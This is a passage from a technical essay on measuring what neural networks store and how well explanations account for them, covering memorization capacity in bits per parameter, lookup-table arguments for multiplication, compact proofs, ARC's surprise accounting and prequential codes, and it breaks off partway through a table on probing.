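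Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width. With 100 repetitions, they stored 1 bit per parameter. When each useful fact still appeared 100 times but seven-eighths of the training tokens were meaningless text, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20.

### Why the estimates differ

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted every token towards the total. In the biography experiment, the network had to learn from varied sentences which facts went with each person's name, and whatever it stored about the wording did not count. Training also differed. Morris and colleagues showed each network about two billion sequences, so each sequence in a dataset of a million appeared about 2,000 times.

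Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found lower values of about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer networks and 1 for twelve-layer networks. They trained on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences, showing some far more often than others. Their settings imply that a twelve-layer network was trained on the most common sequence about four million times and the rarest about 40 times. The low values are unsurprising given what Allen-Zhu and Li found about exposure.

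In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts without error. To try to remove the effects of insufficient training, they allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and tried many training settings for each model size. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the smallest successful transformers stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

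Their study also shows that the result depends heavily on which parameters one counts. Researchers often leave the embedding table, which assigns a list of numbers to each token, out of a transformer's reported size. The smallest network that learned all 49,920 facts had only 4,617 parameters outside this table. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so these parameters alone would have had to hold about 150 bits each, far more than their precision allows. The embedding table had another 316,000 parameters and must have held most of the information. Counting only the parameters outside the table would therefore wrongly rule out a lookup table.

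| Study | What the networks stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | 3.5 in 16-bit precision, 3.8 in 32-bit |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts from imaginary biographies | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, without errors | 2.0 to 2.2 for larger sets, 0.7 to 1.8 for smaller ones |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit sequences of unequal frequency | 0.5 to 1 |

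All of these numbers describe what training achieved. Morris and colleagues call theirs a lower bound on capacity, since training may miss the best possible weights. But ruling out a lookup table requires an upper bound. If a network could hold 6 bits per parameter, a calculation that assumes 3.6 might rule out a table that would fit.

One safe response is to limit the capacity estimate to the number of bits used to store each weight, which we can reduce by rounding. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their networks' weights to 8 bits without losing any stored knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. If a network still gives correct answers after its weights are rounded to 8 bits, its parameters hold at most 8 bits each, however well training worked. This limit is about twice the highest measured capacity, but for many tasks a factor of two doesn't change whether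 a lookup table would fit.

### Multiplication

Multiplication is one such task. There are a million pairs of numbers with up to three digits. Their products are below a million, so each takes up to log2(10^6) ≈ 19.9 bits, and a plain table of all the answers takes about 2 × 10^7 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 5.5 million parameters could hold it. For numbers with up to five digits, there are 10^10 pairs and up to 33.2 bits per product, so the table takes 3.3 × 10^11 bits and would need a network with 92 billion parameters.

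| Digits in each number | Size of the table in bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at the 16-bit ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 × 10^7 | 5.5 million | 10 million | 1.2 million |
| 4 | 2.7 × 10^9 | 740 million | 1.3 billion | 170 million |
| 5 | 3.3 × 10^11 | 92 billion | 170 billion | 21 billion |
| 6 | 4.0 × 10^13 | 11 trillion | 20 trillion | 2.5 trillion |

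These figures come from arithmetic, not from training networks to hold such tables. They are also upper estimates, because products are not spread evenly over the possible values. The million pairs of three-digit numbers have only about a quarter of a million different products, so fewer than 18 bits per answer are enough. Since a × b equals b × a, a table can also leave out almost half of the pairs. Together, these savings shrink the three-digit table to about 9 million bits, or 2.5 million parameters.

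A language model with a billion parameters might correctly multiply random pairs of five-digit numbers. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 1% of the plain table, or 2% of the table without the repeated pairs. Even at the 16-bit ceiling, it could hold less than a tenth of the smaller table. These figures assume that the model stores only products, but it must also use its parameters for everything else it has learned.

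A model with a trillion parameters has room for the five-digit table. But adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the number of pairs by 100, and the six-digit table would need about ten times as many parameters as the model has. For any network, the table stops fitting at some number of digits. The argument then depends on whether the network still multiplies numbers of that length correctly.

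### When the table would fit

Counting bits cannot show whether a network uses a lookup table if the network has room for one. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small transformers to add and subtract single digits, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. There are 200 single-digit problems, and each answer has about 4 bits of entropy, so a table of the answers takes about 800 bits. The smallest network had 1,460 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could have held the table six times over.

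This smallest network nevertheless got all four of the missing problems right. Three larger networks, with 5,260 to 10.6 million parameters, got all four wrong and every other problem right. Four problems are little evidence, and Barron and White reported the best result from many checks during training, scored partly on the missing problems. But repeated success on them is hard to explain if the network only stored the answers it had seen.

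The experiment also shows that the capacity estimates can be unreliable for a new design. Barron and White gave networks of the same kinds 50 sentences about capital cities, none longer than 24 characters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest network, with 1,930 parameters, should have been able to store almost 7,000 bits. That is far more than the sentences contain, since much of each one is the same few words, yet the network recalled only 8% of the capitals.

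### What exclusion leaves open

A network that isn't a lookup table may still not be running a general algorithm. Barron and White tested their smallest network on problems with numbers up to 19. Excluding problems with only single-digit numbers, it got none of the additions and fewer than 5% of the subtractions right. What it had learned solved the missing single-digit problems but few problems with larger numbers.

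Part of the network may still be a table, because counting bits rules out a table of 10^10 products but not a small one. Anyone who multiplies on paper, for example, uses a table of the 100 products of single digits, which takes at most 700 bits, and combines its entries by a fixed procedure.

Compressed tables are harder to exclude. The ceiling of 16 bits per parameter applies to arbitrary answers, but the answers to multiplication problems follow patterns. The calculation therefore rules out only tables stored without using any pattern beyond those we have already subtracted. Training can find such patterns. Basareh and colleagues gave their networks sets of facts in which half followed from the other half, as "B is a sibling of A" follows from "A is a sibling of B". For sets of 360 facts or more, learning these took a smaller network than learning the same number of unrelated facts. The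 advantage appeared only when they searched widely for good training settings. With the usual limited search, both kinds of facts required networks of the same size.

A network may also rely on many rough rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how several language models do arithmetic. They identified the part of each model that accounts for most of its arithmetic behaviour, then looked at individual neurons in it. Many neurons implemented simple heuristics, such as activating when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Combining these heuristics, in no particular order, explained most of the models' accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise the answers nor use a robust algorithm.

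### Is there a clear difference between a table and a computation?

A commenter on Harwood's post objected that the distinction between a lookup table and a computation is somewhat arbitrary. Harwood allows a table to use a program that decodes its entries, and with enough decoding, a table becomes a computation. The commenter suggested two programs that fall in between. One tries every possible y until it finds one that passes a check for being the right answer for x. The other divides x by some number and looks up the answer for the remainder.

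Harwood accepted that programs form a spectrum but defended the distinction between lookup tables and other programs. In a lookup table, every input has its own row, which represents that input and its output. Compressing the entries preserves these rows, but taking a remainder makes many inputs share a row, so a program that does this contains a table but is not one as a whole. Such a program can be shorter than the bound, and Harwood regards this as a correct result because the program captures something about the function.

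Harwood's reply to the first case, that a program can only check an answer it has already calculated, isn't true in general. One can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it, without having a method for solving the equation. But the reply isn't needed, because the criterion of rows already handles this case: a program that checks every candidate has no rows.

The criterion is harder to apply to neural networks. A network trained on random sequences is as close to a pure table as a network can be, yet each of its weights typically affects many answers, so it has no separate rows. Researchers can sometimes locate the table more roughly. Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on one set of random sequences and then on another, after which the networks had forgotten the first set. They then restored the old weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each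 position in a sequence separately, and kept the new weights of the attention heads. Accuracy on the first set rose above chance. The feed-forward layers therefore held much of what was specific to those sequences, while the attention heads worked with either set.

Counting bits does not require the network to store its answers in rows, and the result can be a matter of degree. If a network reproduces a table of answers but has room for only 2% of the table's bits, it must derive the other 98% from patterns that the answers share. This holds whether one calls the result a computation or a very well compressed table.

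Another commenter argued that the difference between a table and an algorithm rarely matters as much as which algorithm a program uses, and that nearly all real programs mix the two. Harwood did not dispute this, but added that a finite table must fail somewhere if there are more inputs than entries, so knowing that a program is a table helps predict its behaviour on untested inputs. Knowing that it isn't a table helps less, because long multiplication and a large collection of heuristics could both fit in a network much too small for the table, and they would fail on different problems.

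## Scoring an explanation in bits

Long multiplication and a collection of heuristics are two explanations of the same network, and comparing them requires scoring each one as a whole. Researchers have proposed two ways to do this. One turns an explanation into a proof about the network's accuracy, then measures the proof's length and how much accuracy it guarantees. The other, surprise accounting, gives each explanation a single total in bits.

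### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

All of these networks work in much the same way. The attention head scores each number by its size, and a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The head then copies what it attends to into the output, so the network usually returns the largest number. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, accuracy changed by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point.

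To turn this account into a proof, they write a procedure that calculates a number from a network's weights. They then prove that, for any network of this design, this number is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. Running the procedure on a particular network completes the proof for that network. The general argument is short compared with the calculation, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

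The shortest proof involves no calculation and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64^4 ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 operations and requires no understanding of the network.

A third proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, uses the separate paths in the network's calculation. One determines where the head attends, another what it copies, and a third runs directly from the last number to the output. They use this structure to prove that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, it is also right on every sequence built from the same numbers. A simple sequence contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To certify the answer for 50, 12, 31, 7, for example, the proof checks sequences such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. The number of simple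 sequences grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position, hence the name. The proof takes about 2^25 operations, 4 million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

Proofs that are even shorter avoid going through every combination of three numbers by using the fact that the network's attention to a number rises steeply with the number's size. If the other numbers are far enough below the largest one, the proof treats them as a group and assumes that the network copies whichever of them would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants of this approach, for a total of 102 strategies.

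| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the regrouping trick described below | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

The last column gives the number of unexplained dimensions, which are the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of them, which supports the idea that a short proof requires some understanding of the mechanism.

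### Why short proofs guarantee less

A proof takes less work if it leaves out how different parts of the network vary together, but it must then allow for the worst combination of their values. Suppose a network's margin of safety is the sum of two terms, y and −y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is just z, so the margin never falls below −0.1. Minimizing each term separately gives 0 for the first and −10.1 for the second, which proves only that the margin is at least −10.1.

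The regrouping trick fixes this by moving the predictable part of the second term, −y, into the first before taking the two minimums, which makes the bound −0.1. In the experiments, it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the number of operations much. A loose bound can therefore come from clumsy algebra as well as from a wrong explanation.

Other errors have no predictable part to move. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Almost all of the product lies in a single component, about 620 times as large as the next, so keeping only that component causes little error. Simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying them would take even less computation, but the proof would then have to allow for how the small errors in all four could reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting limit on the error was orders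 of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

Errors without structure usually cancel. If a hundred independent errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01, their sum is typically about 0.1 but can be as large as 1. A proof may use the smaller figure only if it shows that the errors cancel, and there may be no short reason why they do. Gross and colleagues, who studied only one-layer networks, suspect that this problem is common in neural networks and gets worse as errors pass through more layers.

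Despite these problems, proof length and tightness can show how well an explanation fits a particular network, which the length of a rule alone can't do. The bound is calculated from the network's weights, so the same proof strategy gives different bounds for different networks. Among proofs that simplified the attention scores to a single component, the bounds were tighter for networks in which that component was more dominant. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the component's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

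The method can't always rank two explanations. The cubic proof guarantees 25 percentage points more than the sub-cubic one but is about 16 times as long, and there is no rule for weighing the tighter guarantee against the extra length. One proof is clearly better only if it is at least as short and at least as tight as the other.

### Adding up the surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, funded the work on compact proofs but considers proofs too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a weaker kind of argument, called a heuristic explanation, in which one assumes that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship between them. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate if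 one treats the digits as random. Unlike the conclusion of a proof, this estimate would have to change if someone discovered a relevant pattern.

ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the networks that find the largest of several numbers. It follows roughly the same steps as the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. The resulting estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs, but it isn't guaranteed.

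Surprise accounting scores such an explanation with a sum:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts how often the explanation relies on facts about the network that could have been otherwise. A fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit, and a fact that had a one-in-four chance adds two. The second term measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is if we accept the explanation. The two terms correspond to a proof's length and tightness, but both are in bits, so they can be added.

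### A circuit that is always true

ARC illustrates the calculation with a circuit that has eight yes-or-no inputs. The circuit has two halves, and each half passes all eight inputs through three layers of four, two and one gates. A final gate combines their results. Every gate is either an AND or an OR, and some gate inputs first pass through a NOT, which reverses them. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2^8 = 256 possible inputs.

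Without an explanation, we treat each output as a fair coin toss. The probability of getting TRUE 256 times is then 2^(−256), so the surprise is 256 bits.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so each TRUE now costs log2(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits instead of 1. Noticing that the gate is an OR and not an AND costs 1 bit:

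1 + 256 × log2(4/3) ≈ 107.25 bits

The next explanation adds a pattern in the NOTs. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two inputs to the final gate are also counterparts, which makes 15 pairs. In the first layer, exactly one member of each pair has a NOT. In all later layers, either both have one or neither does. Describing each pair takes one bit and specifying the OR gate takes one more, so the explanation is 16 bits long.

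Under this pattern, counterparts in the first layer are always opposites, with a correlation of −1. In the next layer, if one gate in a pair is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are opposites again. If both gates are the same type, the correlation is zero on average over the two types. This explanation doesn't specify the gate types, so we assume that each case is equally likely, which means each layer of gates halves the correlation. After three layers of gates it is −0.125.

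If the two inputs to the final OR gate were unrelated, both would be false a quarter of the time. The correlation reduces this to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, so the gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. The total is now

16 + 256 × log2(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

The last explanation adds that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven pairs of gates, so stating this takes another 7 bits. The bottom half is now the negation of the top half, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One half is always true, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE, which leaves no surprise.

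| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last explanation is a proof, but the best explanation doesn't have to be one. If the circuit were a cryptographic hash function, which is designed so that its outputs look random, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the outputs as random.

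### Knowing when to stop

A total of 23 bits is much better than 107, but an even shorter explanation might exist. ARC tests for this by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the phenomenon. One bit of optimisation halves the set of possible circuits, so choosing one circuit in a thousand takes about 10 bits. If the surprise and the optimisation match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

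In this example, the amount of optimisation is known because ARC built the circuit. It chose the gates and NOTs in the top half at random, copied them to the bottom half, negated the copy, and joined the halves with an OR gate. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices that would otherwise have been random. A random circuit would match all 23 about once in 2^23 (8.4 million) tries, so the explanation takes exactly 23 bits. Someone who had found only the pattern of NOTs would have a total of 107 bits, and the extra 84 would show that they had missed something.

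The same test determines whether a lookup table is a good explanation. If a network has memorised random facts, no explanation has a lower total surprise than a list of those facts, so the table is good enough. If the network generalises, an explanation that uses the general rule may have a lower total than the table.

For most trained networks, nobody knows how many bits of optimisation the training applied. The number of bits in the weights is an upper limit, but usually far too high to be useful. An explanation whose total is below this limit may still be missing most of the structure.

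### How the verdict depends on the reference class

Each bit count in the calculation depends on the reference class we compare the circuit with. In ARC's reference class, every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and every gate input has an even chance of passing through a NOT. The reference class has the same role here as the reference language has in measuring description length.

One reader asked why noticing the OR gate takes only 1 bit, since an explanation must also specify which gate is meant. Picking out one of 15 gates would take another 3.9 bits. But all three explanations include the final gate, so this would raise their totals equally and leave their order unchanged.

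Other changes do affect the order. The explanation with the pattern of NOTs scores just 0.08 bits better than the one with only the OR gate, and it uses 15 more facts. If each fact took 1.01 bits to state instead of 1, the totals would be 107.33 bits with the pattern and 107.26 without it, so the simpler explanation would score better. It would also score better if we counted 254 inputs instead of all 256, because the pattern saves about 0.059 bits per input and needs 255 inputs to offset the 15 bits its extra facts take. A difference of 0.08 bits is too small to show that either explanation is better.

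The full explanation's lead of 84 bits is much more secure. It relies on 22 more facts than the explanation with only the OR gate, and each would have to take about 4.8 bits to specify before the two totals were equal. If the reference class allowed all 16 possible gates with two inputs, each equally likely, specifying a gate would take 4 bits. The full explanation would then need 4 bits for the final gate, 15 for the NOTs and 28 for the seven pairs of gates. The total of 47 bits is less than half of what the OR gate alone leaves unexplained. As with the invariance theorem for description lengths, a difference has to be large enough to be sure of surviving a change in the standard of comparison.

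An unusual enough reference class can still greatly change the full explanation's total. If the class contained only circuits in which the bottom half negates the top half, the explanation would take 1 bit, for the final OR gate. The amount of optimisation would also fall to 1 bit, because every circuit in the class would share the rest of the pattern. The stopping rule therefore works only if the explanation and the optimisation are measured against the same reference class.

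In replies to readers, ARC's author agreed that the choice of reference class was somewhat arbitrary and called it an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise. The author mentioned a forthcoming paper on the subject but said the central problem remained unresolved. ARC also wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that rely on subjective ones without an exact probability distribution. That would make the method more flexible but make it harder for two people to agree on a total.

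### Explaining a circuit instead of replacing it

Surprise accounting adds up the same two bit counts as MDL, but under MDL we can replace the circuit with a simpler model. If the data are the 256 inputs and their outputs, the best model is the constant TRUE. If the model has to be a circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, something like "x1 or not x1" is enough. Both models fit the data perfectly with far fewer than 23 bits.

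Neither model explains why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE. It has 15 gates, and changing any one of them could change the output. Surprise accounting holds the circuit fixed and looks for facts about its gates that make the output unsurprising. Under this method, the explanation "it always outputs TRUE" scores the same number of bits as no explanation, because it repeats the 256 outputs without deriving them from the gates.

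For the networks trained on parentheses, MDL always selects the same rule. Surprise accounting could select different explanations for a network that counts and one that checks nesting, because the explanations it scores must refer to the network's weights. No one has published a surprise accounting calculation for these networks.

Someone choosing a model to predict more data from the same source should use MDL. A guarantee that holds however the errors combine needs a proof, and a loose one may be enough if the required accuracy is low. Surprise accounting is more useful to someone who already has a network and wants to know how much of its behaviour remains unexplained.

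### Testing the standard on tiny networks

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) applies this standard to a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC defines an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss or, in practice, its accuracy. An estimate is mechanistic if it is derived from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its answers.

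Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator accounts for those 100 outputs, but without a structural reason to expect similar outputs elsewhere, it should estimate 100/2^n, where 2^n is the total number of inputs. It may estimate 1 only if it receives an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

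ARC judges these estimates by two standards. The first, surprise accounting, counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The second, which is usually easier, compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation.

ARC points out a loophole in the second standard. An explanation could simply state the network's accuracy, which would make the estimate perfect with almost no effort. Limiting the explanation's length doesn't help, because the answer is short. ARC's solution is to require the same explanation to support accurate estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. Surprise accounting closes the loophole by counting any unexplained number in the explanation as surprise.

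The AlgZoo networks that ARC studied most closely find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read the sequence one number at a time. After each number, they update a small set of hidden values, called neurons here, and set any negative ones to zero.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | What ARC could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
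| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood, with less certainty |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Some of the neurons, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

The smallest network reads two numbers, x0 and x1, and has to identify the smaller one. ARC divides all possible pairs into regions. In each region, the difference between the network's two outputs has the form a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are positive. The network chooses correctly when this difference has the same sign as x0 − x1. In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network is always correct. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2^11, so the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal. This gives an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2^11), or 1 in 13,000 pairs, which is very close to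 the measured rate.

The surprise comes from the facts about the weights that this argument had to check:

- The signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of four of them, relative to 1, cost 14 bits.
- Which coefficient is larger in each of the first four regions costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions costs 11 bits each, or 22 bits.

The total is about 40 bits. The steps that hold for every network of this design, such as dividing the pairs into regions, add no bits. ARC considers it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, because it probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. Since ARC judged this figure rather than measuring it, the claim of full understanding is less secure here than for the circuit, whose construction was known. Still, ARC used the analysis to write by hand the weights of a network with 100% accuracy.

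Checking every region of a much deeper network wouldn't count as fully understanding it, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates were about as efficient as sampling, and a hand-built version reached 99.99% accuracy.

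The network with 432 parameters is too deep for this approach. ARC instead looked for neurons with a recognisable function and found several. One approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one. Another tracks how much the latest number raised the maximum. Others compute the maximum while ignoring one recent position. ARC extended this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

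But the handmade network does not explain the trained one, which has only 16 hidden neurons. Eleven of these have mostly dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and the descriptions of the other five are approximate. ARC had no way to calculate how the approximation errors affect accuracy. ARC thinks an estimate for this network that matched sampling would be a major breakthrough, and it published the problem as an open challenge.

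Readers of the post made some progress. One found that a few neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Keane analysed the network in more detail and found that setting every number except the two largest to zero raises its accuracy to 100%. The network also represents the answer differently depending on which of the two comes first.

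Someone asked in reply whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, using correlations derived from the weights rather than merely observed. Keane then worked out which neurons are set to zero at each step. With those neurons known, every remaining step is linear, and the steps combine into a single matrix for each pair of positions. A few components of each matrix account for most of the variation in the outputs. This is a much simpler description of the network, but it does not yet predict how often the network is wrong.

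### Progress on random networks

ARC's later results concern untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which pass inputs through a series of layers without attention heads. The weights are random, and the task is to estimate a particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

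The method starts with a summary of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. The simplest summary contains only the means. A better one adds the covariances, and further terms describe how far the distribution departs from a normal one. In a wide random network these further terms are usually small, so the method can stop after a few. Including more terms makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

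For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough, the number of layers is fixed and the network uses polynomial activation functions. In their tests on the more common networks that set negative values to zero, with four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the method still often had a longer running time, because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

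The new method's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. Taking n samples gives almost no information about an event much rarer than one in n. For events a hundred times rarer than one in n, the new method's estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true probability, using a similar number of operations.

These results don't carry over to trained networks, because training can make specific high-order terms important and the method would leave them out. ARC suggests finding a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random. Describing that distribution and then the weights would be a two-part code, so a good explanation would also be a good compression of the weights. ARC doubts the idea works in exactly this form, because a network could first apply a function to its weights that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The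 useful structure might then be in the result and not in the weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires identifying a network's structure and using it to improve an estimate. It describes continued failure on simple examples as a serious warning sign. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) opens the easier problem of random networks to outsiders, with at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates.

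In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's returning executive director distinguishes two assumptions behind this research. The director considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than an even chance to the second assumption, that finding an explanation for a network isn't much harder than training it.

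## Measuring in bits what training had to supply

Surprise accounting needs a written explanation, which nobody has for most trained networks, but the prequential code needs only a record of how the network learned. This code is relevant to disputes about where an ability came from. When a network does well after some training, the training data may have supplied the necessary information, or the network may already have contained most of it.

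### From losses to bits

Suppose a sender has 1,000 inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a receiver has the same inputs without the labels. Both hold identical copies of a network and have agreed on every detail of its training.

1. The sender encodes the first block of labels using the network's predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log2 p bits.
2. The receiver decodes the block with the same predictions.
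3. Both train their copies on all the labels sent so far, which keeps the copies identical.
4. They repeat this with the next block until the receiver has every label.

The length of the code is the sum of these costs:

L_preq = Σ −log2 p(label i | input i, labels in earlier blocks)

The table gives invented losses, in bits per label, for three cases. All three networks start at chance, so their loss on the first block is 1 bit per label.

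| Labels | Quick learner | Slow learner | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 401 to 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total code length in bits | 180 | 430 | 1,000 |

For the quick learner, the total code length is 100 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.3 + 200 × 0.1 + 600 × 0.05 = 180 bits. If we plot the loss against the number of labels already sent, each block is a rectangle whose width is its number of labels and whose height is its loss per label. The code length is therefore the area under the learning curve. The quick and the slow learner may end up equally accurate, but the slow learner's code is 250 bits longer.

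### How many of the bits describe the network

By the end, the receiver has both the labels and the final network. The regret estimates the network's share of the code. It is the code's total length minus the bits that the labels would take if the receiver had the final network from the start. If all three final networks have a loss of 0.02 bits per label on their training data, the labels would take 20 bits in each case, and the regrets are 160, 410 and 980 bits.

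Yang and colleagues, in their study of compression and generalization, worked out which description length the regret limits. Take deterministic training on fixed inputs. Let P(y) be the true probability of the labels y, and let T(θ) be the probability that training ends at the weights θ when the labels are drawn from P. By Bayes' rule, someone who saw only the final weights would give the actual labels a probability of P(y)/T(θ). Yang and colleagues assume that the final network gives the labels at least this probability. Taking logarithms and adding L_preq to both sides gives

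regret ≥ −log2 T(θ) + [L_preq − log2(1/P(y))]

The bracketed term is how many more bits the prequential code uses than the ideal code for the labels, so its average cannot be negative. The average regret is therefore at least the average of −log2 T(θ), the number of bits needed to pick out the final weights from all those the same training could have produced with other labels. This number is a description length in a particular reference language, and it has no direct connection to the length of an explanation a person could read.

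The assumption fails for networks that fit their labels poorly, and it can fail for networks that memorise so thoroughly that their weights reveal every label. Yang and colleagues could not check it directly, so they tested whether the regret predicts the gap between training loss and test loss. Across 540 image classifiers, the correlation was 0.92. Some of this correlation follows from how the regret is computed. The code encodes each block before the network trains on it, so the regret per label is roughly the loss on unseen data during training minus the final training loss, which already resembles the gap.

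### Probes and arbitrary labels

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input. If the probe succeeds, the activations may represent the property in an accessible form, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training data.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this using ELMo, a 2018 language model. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so Hewitt and Liang attributed success on the control task to the probe memorising them.

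A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the arbitrary ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the arbitrary tags to 80.6% and left accuracy on the real tags almost unchanged. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and recommended probes with high selectivity.

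Critics objected to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has only one tag in the control task. The best solution to the control task is therefore memorisation, so it differs from part-of-speech tagging in more than whether the network had learned the answers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on arbitrary tags comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% of them right, although other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. Activations can't contain the arbitrary tags, but they can make words easy to identify, which makes the tags easier to memorise.

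Voita and Titov (2020) replaced accuracy with code length in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They sent the labels in 11 blocks, the first containing 0.1% of the data and the last half of it. The code lengths below are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on arbitrary tags | Code length for real tags | Code length for arbitrary tags |
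|---|---|---|---|---|
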